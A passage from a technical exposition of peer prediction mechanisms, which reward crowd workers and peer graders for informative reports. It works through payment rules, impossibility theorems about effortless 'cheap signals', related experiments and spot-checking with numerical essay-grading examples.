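Even that equilibrium disappears if every student has some chance of being compared with a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant who always reads. The requester doesn't need to know which graders these are. The theorem holds however small the chance is, but it doesn't specify how large β must be. If 5% of comparisons are with a trusted grader who is right 80% of the time and all the other students guess, reading earns 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 times β. If the effort of reading is worth 2 points, β would have to be above 222.

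### More than two possible answers

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, by Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, extends the method to tasks with several possible answers. They find that paying for exact matches still works if a worker's seeing one signal makes every other signal less likely for a peer. A question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks probably meets this condition. Grades often don't, because a reader who gives an essay 2 out of 5 will expect more 1s and 3s than usual from other readers.

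In an invented example of the problem, two readers sort essays into "poor", "weak" and "good". Each cell gives the probability of a pair of verdicts minus the probability of that pair if the verdicts were independent.

| Ann's verdict | Bob: poor | Bob: weak | Bob: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.12 − 0.0625 = +0.0575 | 0.08 − 0.0625 = +0.0175 | 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075 |
| Weak | 0.08 − 0.0625 = +0.0175 | 0.12 − 0.0625 = +0.0575 | 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075 |
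| Good | 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075 | 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075 | 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15 |

If the requester pays for exact matches and subtracts the matches on different essays, honest readers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.265. If both write "poor" whenever they think "weak", they also collect the two off-diagonal cells of 0.0175 each, for a total of 0.30, so the payment rewards them for hiding a distinction the requester asked for.

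The Correlated Agreement mechanism removes this gain by treating any pair with a positive cell as a match. "Poor" and "weak" now count as a match, so honest readers earn 0.30. No strategy can earn more, because honest readers already collect every positive cell and no negative one. A constant answer still earns zero, since every row and column sums to zero.

But readers who merge the two lower grades also earn 0.30, so they have no reason to tell "poor" from "weak". Shnayder and colleagues prove that for cells in this pattern, no table of scores can make honesty strictly the best choice, even if the requester knows every number. The mechanism rewards readers for effort, but not always for reporting everything they learned.

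The requester must know which cells are positive, though not how large they are. With many tasks, the requester can estimate the signs from half the tasks and use them to score the other half. Readers cannot gain by influencing the estimate, because no other table and strategy would pay them more than the true table and honest reports. The number of tasks that the paper proves sufficient grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two answers to five multiplies it by about 16.

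Shnayder and colleagues checked these conditions on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 courses at a large online-course provider. The assessments covered 104 questions, each with up to five possible scores. The condition for paying on exact matches held for about a third of the questions with three possible scores and for none with four or five. In roughly half of the 104 questions, no two scores had the same pattern of positive and negative cells, so Correlated Agreement could reward students for telling all the scores apart. No such payment was in force when the students graded, so we can't infer from these data how they would have graded for pay. The analysis also assumes that the recorded grades were close to what students thought.

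### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) present these schemes as cases of a general principle, the mutual information paradigm. The requester pays each worker the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. By the data-processing inequality, she cannot raise this payment by altering her reports. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an unbiased estimate of Shannon mutual information, so the paradigm also covers peer prediction with a known prior and the Bayesian Truth Serum.

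The score of 0.18 is half the total-variation figure of 0.36. Two careful students both write "good" with probability 0.34, both write "bad" with probability 0.34, and disagree in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.16. If their answers were independent, each of these four probabilities would be 0.25. Each differs from 0.25 by 0.09, so the absolute differences add up to 0.36. The payment counts only the positive differences, which make up half of that total because the signed differences always sum to zero. In the example with three grades, the positive differences add up to 0.30 and the total-variation figure is 0.60.

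This gives a second proof that students earn the most when they are all honest. Whatever they report, the payment from a table of zeros and ones is at most the sum of the positive gaps between their reports, which is half the mutual information of those reports. Altering the reports cannot raise their mutual information above that of the original signals.

The fixed table does not guarantee that honesty pays whatever Bob does. If Bob reports the opposite of every verdict, Ann's honest grades are as informative about his as before, but she earns −0.18 for them. If the requester paid her the mutual information itself, Bob's reversal would not reduce her pay. Kong and Schoenebeck's own mechanisms pay this way and make honesty a dominant strategy, but they assume a very large number of tasks. With few tasks, even coin tosses produce gaps by chance, and a formula that adds up the absolute sizes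 of the gaps would count them as information.

### Getting by with four tasks

A determinant avoids the problem with absolute sizes. Kong introduced a payment based on one in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*. For yes-or-no tasks, the requester takes two tasks that both workers have answered. The pair of tasks scores +1 if both workers say yes on one and no on the other. It scores −1 if they disagree on both tasks and each worker gives a different answer on each task. Otherwise, it scores 0. For two workers who are right 80% of the time, the expected score is 2 × 0.34² − 2 × 0.16² = 0.18. The requester then scores two more tasks in the same way and multiplies the two scores, so the expected payment is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324.

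Multiplying the two factors makes honesty a dominant strategy. If Bob reverses all his answers, both factors become negative but their product does not change, so Ann still does best by being honest. The requester doesn't need to know the prior or which answers are correlated.

The drawback is noisy payments. With four tasks, the payment differs from zero only 8% of the time. If each task takes effort worth 2 points, the average payment must be at least 8 points, so the requester has to multiply payments by at least 247. Workers would then usually get nothing and occasionally win or lose 247 points.

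Some informative answers also earn nothing on average. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) gives an example with three answers, which could be "yes", "no" and "unsure". A worker who thinks "yes" expects her peer to say "yes" half the time, "no" a sixth of the time and "unsure" a third of the time. For a worker who thinks "no", the first two figures are swapped. An unsure worker expects each answer a third of the time, which is the average of the other two forecasts. This makes the determinant zero, so the expected payment is zero whatever anyone does.

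### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) treat a peer's answer as an error-prone copy of the truth. Their surrogate scoring rules use the peer's error rate to adjust the payment so that the errors cancel out on average.

Suppose a requester wants to pay 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and knows that peers are right 80% of the time. Under Liu and Chen's formula, a match with a peer pays 1.33 and a mismatch costs 0.33. A worker with the correct answer matches 80% of the time and earns an average of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. A worker with a wrong answer matches 20% of the time and earns an average of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The average payments are therefore the same as if the requester knew the truth. But if peers are right only 60% of the time, a match must pay 3 and a mismatch must cost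 2, and these amounts grow without limit as peers' accuracy approaches 50%, the level of guessing.

The requester can work out the workers' error rates from the reports themselves by giving each task to three workers and counting how often one, two and all three say yes. These frequencies determine the error rates and the share of tasks whose true answer is yes, provided the requester knows which answer is more common. Otherwise, the requester couldn't tell honest workers from workers who all reversed their answers on tasks where the shares of true yes and no answers were swapped.

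The scores then measure accuracy, so the requester can use them to identify good workers. The method needs many workers and tasks, and two possible answers that are not equally common. It also assumes that, for a given true answer, workers' mistakes are independent of one another. This assumption fails if the requester pools easy questions with ones that most people get wrong, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of human judgements and found that its scores ranked reports in much the same order as scores based on the true answers. This supports using the method to measure accuracy, but provides little evidence on whether paying workers by these scores makes them work harder.

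### Experiments with people

In 2016, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca studied effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum, which pays workers for matching a peer's answer and pays more if that answer is rare. A simple version pays 1 divided by the share of workers who give the matching answer. Suppose 6% of workers write Maine and 89% write Florida. Given her beliefs from the previous section, the geographer expects a 20% chance that her peer writes Maine and a 78% chance that he writes Florida. She therefore expects to earn 0.20/0.06 = 3.3 on average for Maine and 0.78/0.89 = 0.9 for Florida. Someone who believes the answer is Florida expects 1.0 for Florida and 0.8 for Maine.

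As Zhang and colleagues note, this method needs a weaker assumption than output agreement does. It assumes that a peer is more likely to give a particular answer when the worker's own signal matches that answer than when the worker has any other signal. Radanovic and Faltings's 2013 version of the truth serum relies on the same assumption. Each worker can do as little as one task, but the requester needs enough workers to estimate the shares. In the 80% example, honest workers earn 1.36 on average, while workers who all give the same answer earn 1.

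Radanovic and his co-authors also ran an experiment on a university campus. Shnayder and colleagues cited it in 2016 but said they knew of no systematic study of peer prediction in large online courses. They also cited a 2014 study by Faltings, Pu and Tran in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem, unlike in the Halloween experiment. The 2014 study had many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on one. In a separate simulation by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, artificial workers gradually adopted whatever strategies paid best, and honesty was much more stable when it paid more than the alternatives. That supports subtracting chance agreement, although real workers may learn differently.

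### How many tasks are necessary

If a requester bases payment on a fixed number of tasks, the expected payment is a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible reports. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) uses this fact to turn the search for new mechanisms into a search for polynomials that satisfy the data-processing inequality. Two papers from 2026 show that few such polynomials exist.

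For yes-or-no answers, Aznag and colleagues prove that the determinant payment is the only one possible with four or five tasks, apart from changes of scale. With six tasks, other payments are possible. Aznag and colleagues also find the least noisy way to estimate the determinant payment from any fixed number of tasks, and this estimate does not depend on the order of the tasks.

Kong proves that with n possible answers, no fixed set of fewer than 2n tasks is enough. Yes-or-no questions need four tasks and a five-star scale needs ten, but two students in the same course may have graded fewer than ten of the same essays. The payment must also be zero on average whenever one of the available answers is never used, for instance because no essay deserves one star.

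Oddly, this means that a worker's expected payment can be zero when workers use different scales. Suppose Ann gives one to five stars and Bob answers yes or no. Anything Ann's ratings reveal about Bob's answers could also come from garbling the ratings of someone who uses only two of the five possible ratings. That person's expected payment is zero, so Ann's must be zero too.

The limits apply only to payments that make honesty at least as good as any garbling, for every possible relation between the two workers' signals, and that pay zero for unrelated reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three tasks because they assume that careful workers are right more often than not, and they guarantee honesty only if others are honest. Kong also gives a four-task payment that works for scales of any size if workers can only relabel their answers or ignore what they saw. A requester can instead let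 the number of tasks vary at random. Aznag and colleagues construct a payment of this kind that needs fewer than three tasks on average and works for any two scales, though a worker may sometimes face many more.

### Asking only for a ranking

A requester could reduce the number of tasks by replacing a five-star scale with yes or no, but workers would then know more than they could report. Most earlier mechanisms assume that a worker reports everything she learned. Chen and colleagues point out that these mechanisms' guarantees can fail when she doesn't, and propose asking for rankings instead.

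Each reviewer ranks the same papers. For every pair of papers, she earns 1 if a peer puts them in the same order and loses 1 if the peer reverses them. If two reviewers each put the better paper first 80% of the time, independently of one another, they agree on 68% of pairs and earn an average of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 per pair, twice the score in the essay example. Before anyone reads the papers, either order is equally likely, so the requester knows that chance agreement is 50% without estimating it from other tasks. A reviewer who expects her peers to call every paper acceptable can't use that to copy their answers, because it doesn't tell her which of two papers they will put first.

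The method assumes that reviewers are more likely to perceive any two papers in their true order than in reverse, and that nothing distinguishes the papers in advance. If her peers rank honestly, a reviewer who does the same is then at least as likely to reach each payment threshold as she would be with any other ranking. To prove this, Chen and colleagues turn a dishonest ranking into the honest one by swapping neighbouring papers, and show that no swap lowers her chance of reaching any threshold. The guarantee also holds when reviewers list the best few papers, or sort papers into tiers of fixed size such as accept, borderline and reject.

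Reviewers could still earn the maximum if they all copied the order in which the papers appear on screen. The requester prevents this by shuffling the papers separately for each reviewer. Reviewers then earn more if they are all honest than under any other combination of strategies, except one in which they all completely reverse their answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the payments on simulated rankings and on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. In the simulations, honest rankings earned more than random ones at every threshold. The real sushi rankings did not do so at every threshold, but they still received high payments more often. Average pay also fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking further. These tests show that the payment responds to the quality of a ranking, but not whether it would motivate effort, because nobody made the rankings to earn it.

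### One signal per task

All of these guarantees assume that each task offers a worker one signal, and that making less effort only makes the signal noisier or removes it. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, her judgement becomes a coin toss. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, her ranking contains more random error. A lazy report is then a garbled version of a careful one, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot earn more. But a student who notes an essay's length instead of judging its quality has a different signal, and other students may agree with her about length far more often than about quality.

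## Cheap signals that workers can agree on without effort

A cheap signal is information about a task that workers can get with little or no effort, that varies from task to task, and that tends to look the same to different workers. It may or may not be related to the answer the requester wants. Gao and colleagues work with the extreme case, in which every worker sees exactly the same signal without effort and the signal has no connection with quality. In their later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), the cheap signal is related to quality, though less closely than the expensive signal, and workers agree on it more than they agree on quality.

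Suppose half the essays in a course are long and length is unrelated to quality. Two students mark every long essay "good" and every short one "bad". They earn far more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule than the careful readers in the previous section.

| What both students do | Match on same essay | Match on different essays | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
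| Always write "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Write "good" on long essays only | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The subtraction cancels the agreement between workers who give every essay the same grade. Workers who guess at random give grades that vary from essay to essay but don't match each other's. Workers who grade by length give grades that both match and vary, as honest grades do, so the subtraction doesn't cancel their agreement.

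Two students could also earn 0.50 by phoning each other to agree on a grade for every essay. A requester can make this collusion harder by assigning graders at random and keeping them anonymous. Neither measure affects grading by length, because both students see the same essay. They only need to pick the same feature and interpret it the same way, and "long means good" is an easy guess. Gao and colleagues add that workers could in principle compute an arbitrary code from a task's description and report that. A simpler version would be to approve every essay whose title begins with a letter from A to M.

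### Essays, restaurants and pictures

A student who skims an essay can notice its vocabulary, its sentence structure and whether it has references. Kong and Schoenebeck give the name at the top of the essay as another example. A reviewer can describe a restaurant's decor without ordering food, or judge a film by its trailer.

In the ESP Game, an image-labelling game, words that earlier players have agreed on for a picture become off-limits, which should push later players towards less obvious labels. *Rethinking the ESP Game*, by Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, describes a program that plays without looking at the picture and predicts the next label from the existing ones. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of all pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word. The off-limits list can help players agree without effort, because a player who sees "man" on it can type "guy".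 These figures measure only how predictable the human partners' labels were, and the partners may well have looked at the pictures carefully.

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, explain why players settle on obvious words. In their model, a player who makes little effort thinks only of the most common words that fit the picture, while one who makes more effort considers every word that fits. If players just want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first. Little effort is still the best reply to a partner who works hard, as long as that partner types common words first.

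In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) asked online workers to count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd, which contained 34. They gave some workers a signal to agree on without effort by telling them that earlier images had shown 60 on average. The mean error was about 1.1 without this hint and 5.6 with it. The hint shifted answers towards 60, but they didn't cluster there, so most workers probably did some counting. Hiring more workers can average out random mistakes but can't remove this error, because the hint pulls everyone in the same direction.

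### Why larger payments do not help

Suppose the requester multiplies each score by 20 and reading an essay takes effort worth 2 points. Ann's expected points per essay are as follows.

| Ann's choice | Bob reads | Bob grades by length |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 1.6 | −2 |
| Grades by length | 0 | 10 |

It is an equilibrium for both students to read the essays, and also for both to grade by length. If Ann reads while Bob grades by length, her grades match his half the time whether they are grading the same essay or different ones, so she scores zero despite her effort.

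If the requester multiplies scores by 200 instead, two readers earn 34 points each and two students who grade by length earn 100 each. The gap between the equilibria grows from 8.4 points to 66. A lone reader still loses 2 points, because their score is zero whatever the multiplier. Larger payments make reading worthwhile for a student whose peers read, but they also make grading by length more rewarding for a student whose peers grade by length.

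Grading by length can be Ann's better choice even if she isn't sure that her peers are lazy. If she thinks half of them read and half grade by length, she expects to lose 0.2 points by reading and to earn 5 by grading on length. At a multiplier of 20, reading is better only if she expects more than 88% of her peers to read. Even with unlimited payments, this threshold never falls below about 74%.

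Other payment formulas do no better. With two possible answers, 0.50 is the highest average score that Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment allows, so a signal that takes effort cannot earn more than an effortless one that is evenly balanced and obvious to everyone. Under Kong's four-task determinant payment, careful readers earn 0.0324 and students who grade by length earn 0.25, which is nearly eight times as much rather than about three times. Honesty is a dominant strategy under Kong's payment only for a worker who has a single signal to report.

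### Two impossibility theorems

Gao and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends well beyond these formulas. Their theorems have three premises.

Gao and colleagues call a mechanism universal if a requester can run it without knowing how workers' signals are distributed and with any number of workers from three up. Output agreement, the small-group truth serums and many of the multi-task payments qualify. Miller and colleagues' original peer prediction doesn't qualify because the requester must know the prior, and Prelec's truth serum doesn't because it needs a very large crowd.

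They also assume that pay depends only on what workers report. No trusted grade, word count or other outside observation enters the formula.

Finally, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment can elicit at least two signals from workers, quality and length. A signal is elicitable if there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports it honestly.

Theorem 1 states that every universal mechanism has some situation in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto-dominant. Dominance requires at least one worker to earn strictly more, so a tie doesn't count. The proof swaps the roles of two signals, A and B. Suppose reporting A pays every worker at least as much as reporting B, and pays at least one worker more. If the requester instead wants B and has no use for A, the reports and the payment formula stay the same, so workers still earn more by reporting A and the truthful equilibrium is not dominant. If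 the mechanism never pays more for one signal in this way, as with a flat fee, the truthful equilibrium can't be dominant either.

Theorem 2 adds effort to the model. If the signal the requester wants takes effort and another takes none, there is a situation in which every worker strictly prefers the equilibrium where all report the effortless signal. The proof uses two signals, A and B, chosen so that every worker is paid at least as much when all report A as when all report B. Such a pair always exists, because A and B may have exactly the same distribution. Suppose the requester wants B, which takes effort, and A takes none. When all report B, workers earn no more than when all report A and also bear the effort, so all of them are worse off.

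For instance, students might judge an essay's quality correctly 80% of the time by reading it, and the neatness of its handwriting correctly 80% of the time at a glance. If half the essays are good and half are neat, students earn 0.18 for reporting either quality or neatness, but they only have to read the essay to judge its quality.

Workers in these situations hold both signals, and a worker might be able to use one to predict her peers' reports of the other. If the two are unrelated, as quality and handwriting are here, knowing the quality doesn't help her predict her peers' reports of handwriting, and reporting the low-effort signal remains an equilibrium.

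The theorems show only that every universal mechanism has at least one bad situation. If students who read carefully were right 99% of the time and handwriting were the only signal available without effort, they would earn 0.48, compared with 0.18 for grading by handwriting, and multiplying payments by 7 would make up for the effort of reading. Gao and colleagues describe this as luck, since the requester cannot know whether the wanted signal pays better.

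### Experts who already know the answer

Effort does not appear in Theorem 1, so the theorem applies equally to workers who withhold information. A student who has already read all the essays has no effort left to save, but she and her peers still earn 0.18 each if they report quality and 0.50 each if they report length.

The geographer is in the same position if the requester sets many questions like the one about Africa. For each question, she knows the right answer and the one that most people will guess. The popular guess is a cheap signal because it takes no research, changes from question to question and is common to many workers. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that earlier multi-task models exclude such signals by assumption. In those models, no wrong answer is more tempting than another before a worker starts on a question, but in the question about Africa, Florida is more tempting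 than Kansas.

### Cheap signals that are partly right

A signal that takes little effort can be correct and still displace the one the requester wants. An ESP Game player who types "bird" for a picture of a woodcock gives a correct label, but one that anybody could have given.

In Kong and Schoenebeck's essay model, writing and quality match in four essays out of five, so an opinion of the writing, which takes little effort to form, is useful on its own. Students who report that opinion judge quality correctly 74% of the time, against 70% for those who read for quality. They also earn four times as much under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, 0.32 against 0.08.

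A requester who collects only one grade per essay has no reason to object to students who judge the writing. But with nine grades per essay, the majority of nine readers is right about 90% of the time, because their mistakes are independent and partly cancel. The majority of nine students who judge the writing is right only 80% of the time, and adding graders can't raise that figure because they all misjudge the same essays. These are the good essays with bad prose and the bad essays with good prose, which the requester most needs someone to read.

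Paying students for everything they report can give them little extra reward for judging quality. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate an example in which pay equals the Shannon mutual information with a peer who reads carefully and reports length, writing and quality. A student who does the same earns 0.9305, while one who stops at length and writing earns 0.9190, about 99% as much. Even the students who find grading easiest need 5 units of effort to judge quality and 2 to judge writing, so the requester would have to multiply payments by about 261 to make the extra 3 units worthwhile. Each careful student would then receive about 243 points for 5 units of effort. Multiplying payments does eventually work in this example, but few requesters would accept payments that large.

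### Whether workers would settle on a cheap signal

The theorems compare workers' payoffs in different equilibria, but workers may not end up in the one with the highest payoff. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concede in the 2020 version that hundreds of students could hardly agree on which superficial feature to use, but argue that students who combine several features would still arrive at similar estimates.

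Even if students don't all use the same feature, they can often still earn more than they would by reading carefully. Suppose they split evenly between two unrelated features, such as length and formatting. Each student then has a 50% chance of meeting a peer who uses the same feature and earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.18 for careful reading. With a multiplier of 20 and effort worth 2 points, students could split between as many as six unrelated features and still do better than if everyone read. They would also have a reason to switch to the most popular feature, so an even split would probably not last.

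In the Halloween experiment, players often found the highest-paying equilibrium without talking to each other. Gao, Mao and colleagues found that, under the rule that favoured M&M's, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to nearly half over 20 rounds. Players averaged $1.13 a round, more than they could have expected if all had been honest.

Pay did not fully explain the players' behavior, because they did not turn to honesty even under the rules that paid more for it than for identical claims. So workers might not choose the truthful equilibrium even if a requester could make it the best-paid one.

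Faltings and colleagues object that the Halloween game was repeated, unlike ordinary crowdsourcing, and required no real work. They think workers on a particular task would struggle to coordinate. This objection is good against the risk of constant answers, since strangers who never see each other's reports have little chance to learn that everybody is claiming M&M's. It is weaker against cheap signals, which workers find in the task itself. In the experiment by Faltings and colleagues, the hint of 60 moved people's answers in the same direction without any contact between them. The Halloween players could choose only between honesty, constant claims and mixtures of the two. They had no cheap signal to report, so their behaviour is indirect evidence about students who can grade by length.

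### Which premises a requester can give up

The premise that workers have several signals is the hardest to avoid. A requester can hide authors' names and standardise the formatting, but can't hide length or grammar from someone who has to read the essay. Even a single judgement may contain more information than a worker can report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers workers who see quality as a number but must answer "high" or "low". Payments that encourage truthful reports when signals have only two values generally fail in this setting, because workers near the dividing line may gain by misreporting.

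Learning the distribution of the wanted signal is not enough either. In the essay model, a requester who uses Miller and his co-authors' known-prior rule gives honest readers an average logarithmic score of −0.680. If all the students report length instead, they always match and score higher, at −0.545. The perfect matching might make the requester suspicious, since honest readers should match only 58% of the time. But if the cheap signal were an impression of handwriting on which students also matched 58% of the time, the two sets of reports would look exactly alike. No formula based on the reports alone could separate them, however much the requester knew about how readers behave. The proof of Theorem 2 uses this case. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about workers who copy answers from a language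 model, which a requester can't distinguish from people's own judgements without further assumptions.

What the requester needs is something that treats the two signals differently. There are three candidates.

The most direct remedy is to check some answers against trusted ones. A student who grades essays by length will match a teaching assistant's grades no more often than chance, so the requester can have the assistant grade a few essays and pay students according to how well their grades match.

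Without trusted answers, the requester can rely on knowing which signal is wanted and how it relates to those that take little effort. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that a student who has read an essay can also tell what a student who only skimmed it would say. The reverse is not true, so the requester can pay separately for what reading adds. In the ESP Game, the requester can use word rarity, because descriptive words tend to be rarer than generic ones. Jain and Parkes show that making more effort can be an equilibrium if players prefer to match on rare words, word frequencies roughly follow the pattern found in English, and the rewards for rarity have a suitable form. Google's version gave more points for descriptive labels, but Weber and his co-authors judged the difference too small.

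The remaining candidate is for the requester to measure the cheap signal. A teacher who counts the words in each essay can restrict comparisons to essays of the same length. Students who grade by length then match just as often on different essays as on the same one and earn nothing, while careful readers still earn 0.18. In the counting experiment, Faltings and colleagues offset the hint with a bonus that paid more for matching on answers that the hint made seem unlikely, and accuracy improved by up to 80%. They knew the cheap signal because they had planted it. A teacher who controls for length may not think of formatting, and students who grade by formatting would still earn 0.50.

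## Checking a small share of the answers

A requester who can obtain some trusted answers doesn't have to compare workers with one another. The simplest scheme picks some tasks at random, scores each worker's answers to them against trusted answers, and pays a fixed amount for every other task. Each such comparison is a spot check. Gao and colleagues call the scheme a peer-insensitive mechanism because nobody's pay depends on what other workers report.

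Trusted answers can come from a teaching assistant, or from a critic whom a review site sends to some of its restaurants. These graders don't need to be perfect, as long as their mistakes don't favour the popular error. A trusted grader who shares the belief that Florida is the state closest to Africa would penalise the geographer for answering correctly.

Workers must also be unable to tell which tasks the requester will check. Some requesters plant tasks with known answers among the real ones. But *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) points out that workers who compare their lists can spot the tasks that everyone received and work carefully only on those.

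### How many tasks to check

Gao and colleagues score the checked tasks with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but compare each worker with the trusted grader instead of a peer. The score is their matches on the same essay minus their matches on different essays.

Suppose half the essays are good, careful students are right 80% of the time, and a teaching assistant is right 90% of the time. A careful student's grade matches the assistant's on the same essay if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Their grades on two different essays match half the time, so she earns an average of 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24 per checked essay. If she grades by length, and length is unrelated to quality, her grades match the assistant's half the time whether the essays are the same or different, so she earns nothing on average.

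Let p be the share of essays checked, c the effort of reading one, and W the fixed payment for an unchecked essay. On average she receives

p × 0.24 + (1 − p) × W − c

per essay if she reads, and (1 − p) × W if she grades by length. The fixed payment cancels out, so reading is at least as good if p is at least c/0.24. If the effort is worth 0.06, the assistant has to check 25% of the essays. At exactly 25% the student is indifferent, and with any more checks she strictly prefers to read.

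Other students' behaviour doesn't affect this calculation, so careful work is a dominant strategy. In general, the smallest sufficient share is the cost of effort divided by the difference between what careful and effortless answers earn when checked.

| Situation | Careful work earns | Cheap signal earns | Share to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.24 | 0 | 25% |
| Assistant is always right | 0.30 | 0 | 20% |
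| Assistant is right 70% of the time | 0.12 | 0 | 50% |
| Cheap signal is right 60% of the time | 0.24 | 0.08 | 37.5% |

An expert who already knows the answer saves no effort by reporting something else, so any chance of a check, however small, is enough to make her report it. This holds only if her knowledge predicts the trusted answer better than the low-effort signal does, which Gao and colleagues assume.

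The assumption fails in Kong and Schoenebeck's essay model, where students who judge the writing are right about quality 74% of the time and those who read for quality are right only 70% of the time. If the assistant who checks essays is right 90% of the time, the first group earns 0.19 per checked essay and the second earns 0.16. A student who has formed both opinions should still report the one about the writing, because an essay she finds well written but weak in content has a 55% chance of being good. Checking every essay would not change these incentives.

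### Why peer prediction can require more checks

Gao and colleagues show in their Theorem 3 that, under certain conditions, using peer prediction instead of a fixed payment on the unchecked tasks never lowers the share of tasks the requester must check and can raise it. This holds even though peer prediction draws on more information and has a weaker requirement to meet. They require only that its truthful equilibrium be Pareto-dominant, whereas the fixed payment has to make honesty a dominant strategy.

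The essay example shows how much it can rise if Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment replaces the fixed one.

| What all students do | Pay per checked essay | Pay per unchecked essay |
|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Grade by length | 0 | 0.50 |

The truthful equilibrium can be Pareto-dominant only if reading pays more than grading by length, after subtracting the effort of 0.06, or if a student would rather read even when everyone else grades by length. The requester has to check at least 68% of the essays to meet the first condition and 76% to meet the second, compared with 25% under the fixed payment.

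The proof follows the same steps. Under the fixed payment, a student gains from reading p times the difference it makes to pay on checked tasks, minus the effort. Peer prediction adds a second term, (1 − p) times the difference reading makes to pay on unchecked tasks. If the low-effort signal pays at least as well as honesty on unchecked tasks, this term is zero or negative, so p has to be at least as large as before. The requester can persuade students one at a time under the fixed payment, but has to move a whole group under peer prediction, because a student who switches while the others do not loses money.

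The theorem's main condition is that, if effort were no burden and the requester checked nothing, reporting the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium and would earn workers higher rewards than honesty. Gao and colleagues verify this for all the universal mechanisms they knew of. They assume that all workers see the same low-effort signal, that each of its values is equally common, and that a worker uses one strategy for every task. They also assume that the requester cares only about the number of checks, which suits rewards in marks or points better than money.

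A requester who is satisfied if reading is one possible equilibrium might still prefer peer prediction. If the assistant checks 20% of the essays and the rest earn a fixed payment, no student has a reason to read. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, everyone reading is an equilibrium even without checks. The checks are needed to keep students from preferring the other equilibrium.

Other graders also influence a student's best choice of grade in a different model, a version of the peer-grading tool CrowdGrader described in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015). A student loses marks according to the squared distance between her grade and the instructor's, or her peers' average if the instructor has not graded that submission. Suppose everyone else gives 10 to a submission worth 6, and there is a 50% chance that the instructor grades it. A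 student who knows its true quality does best to give it 8. If all the others reason the same way and give 8, the best grade falls to 7, and then to 6.5, so the grades approach the true value only gradually.

De Alfaro and his co-authors calculate that a five-minute review must have at least a 50% chance of being checked to rule out lazy grades that are a full point off. With the same figures, the minimum falls to 25% if a fixed reward replaces the comparison with peers. They keep the comparison partly for fairness, because without it only the students whom the instructor happened to check could lose marks.

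### Larger rewards and the ban on negative pay

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They attribute that conclusion to three features of the model: the reward for a checked task is fixed in size, a worker's total pay is the sum of the pay for each task, and workers who make no effort all see the same signal.

A larger reward does reduce the number of checks needed. If the requester multiplies the reward by five, careful work earns 1.20 per checked essay, and the minimum share of essays to check falls from 25% to 5% under the fixed payment and from 68% to 25% under the combined scheme. The proof of Theorem 3 works for a reward of any size, so a different reward changes these numbers, but the fixed payment still needs fewer checks.

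The shared signal matters more. If students who don't read can only guess independently of each other, they earn nothing from Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, so reading pays better than guessing even if no essays are checked. The fixed payment still requires checking 25% of the essays. Whether peer prediction reduces or increases the number of checks needed depends on what signal workers share when they skip the work. Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism may be very strong where there are signals that take little effort to observe. They give the example of people labeling a language model's answers, who can judge how authoritative an answer sounds more easily than whether it is true.

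Paying workers the sum of separate payments for each task becomes expensive when payments cannot be negative. A requester who could fine workers heavily would need very few checks, but crowd workers will not hand money back. Suppose a student grades 40 essays, with total effort worth 2.40, and the assistant checks ten of them. If she earns 1 for each match and nothing otherwise, she expects 7.40 if she reads the essays and 5.00 if she doesn't. The 2.40 difference just covers her effort. If the requester could charge her 5.00 in advance, careful work would cost the requester only 2.40. Without the charge it costs 7.40, and a student who reads nothing still collects 5.00 on average.

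The requester can avoid most of this expense by judging the ten checks together. Suppose the student gets a single bonus of 4.20 for matching the assistant at least seven times out of ten. She earns it 75% of the time if she reads and 17% of the time if she guesses, so her expected bonus is 3.16 or 0.72. The difference again covers her effort, but careful work now costs the requester 3.16 instead of 7.40. This works because seven matches are much stronger evidence of effort than a single match, which a guesser gets half the time.

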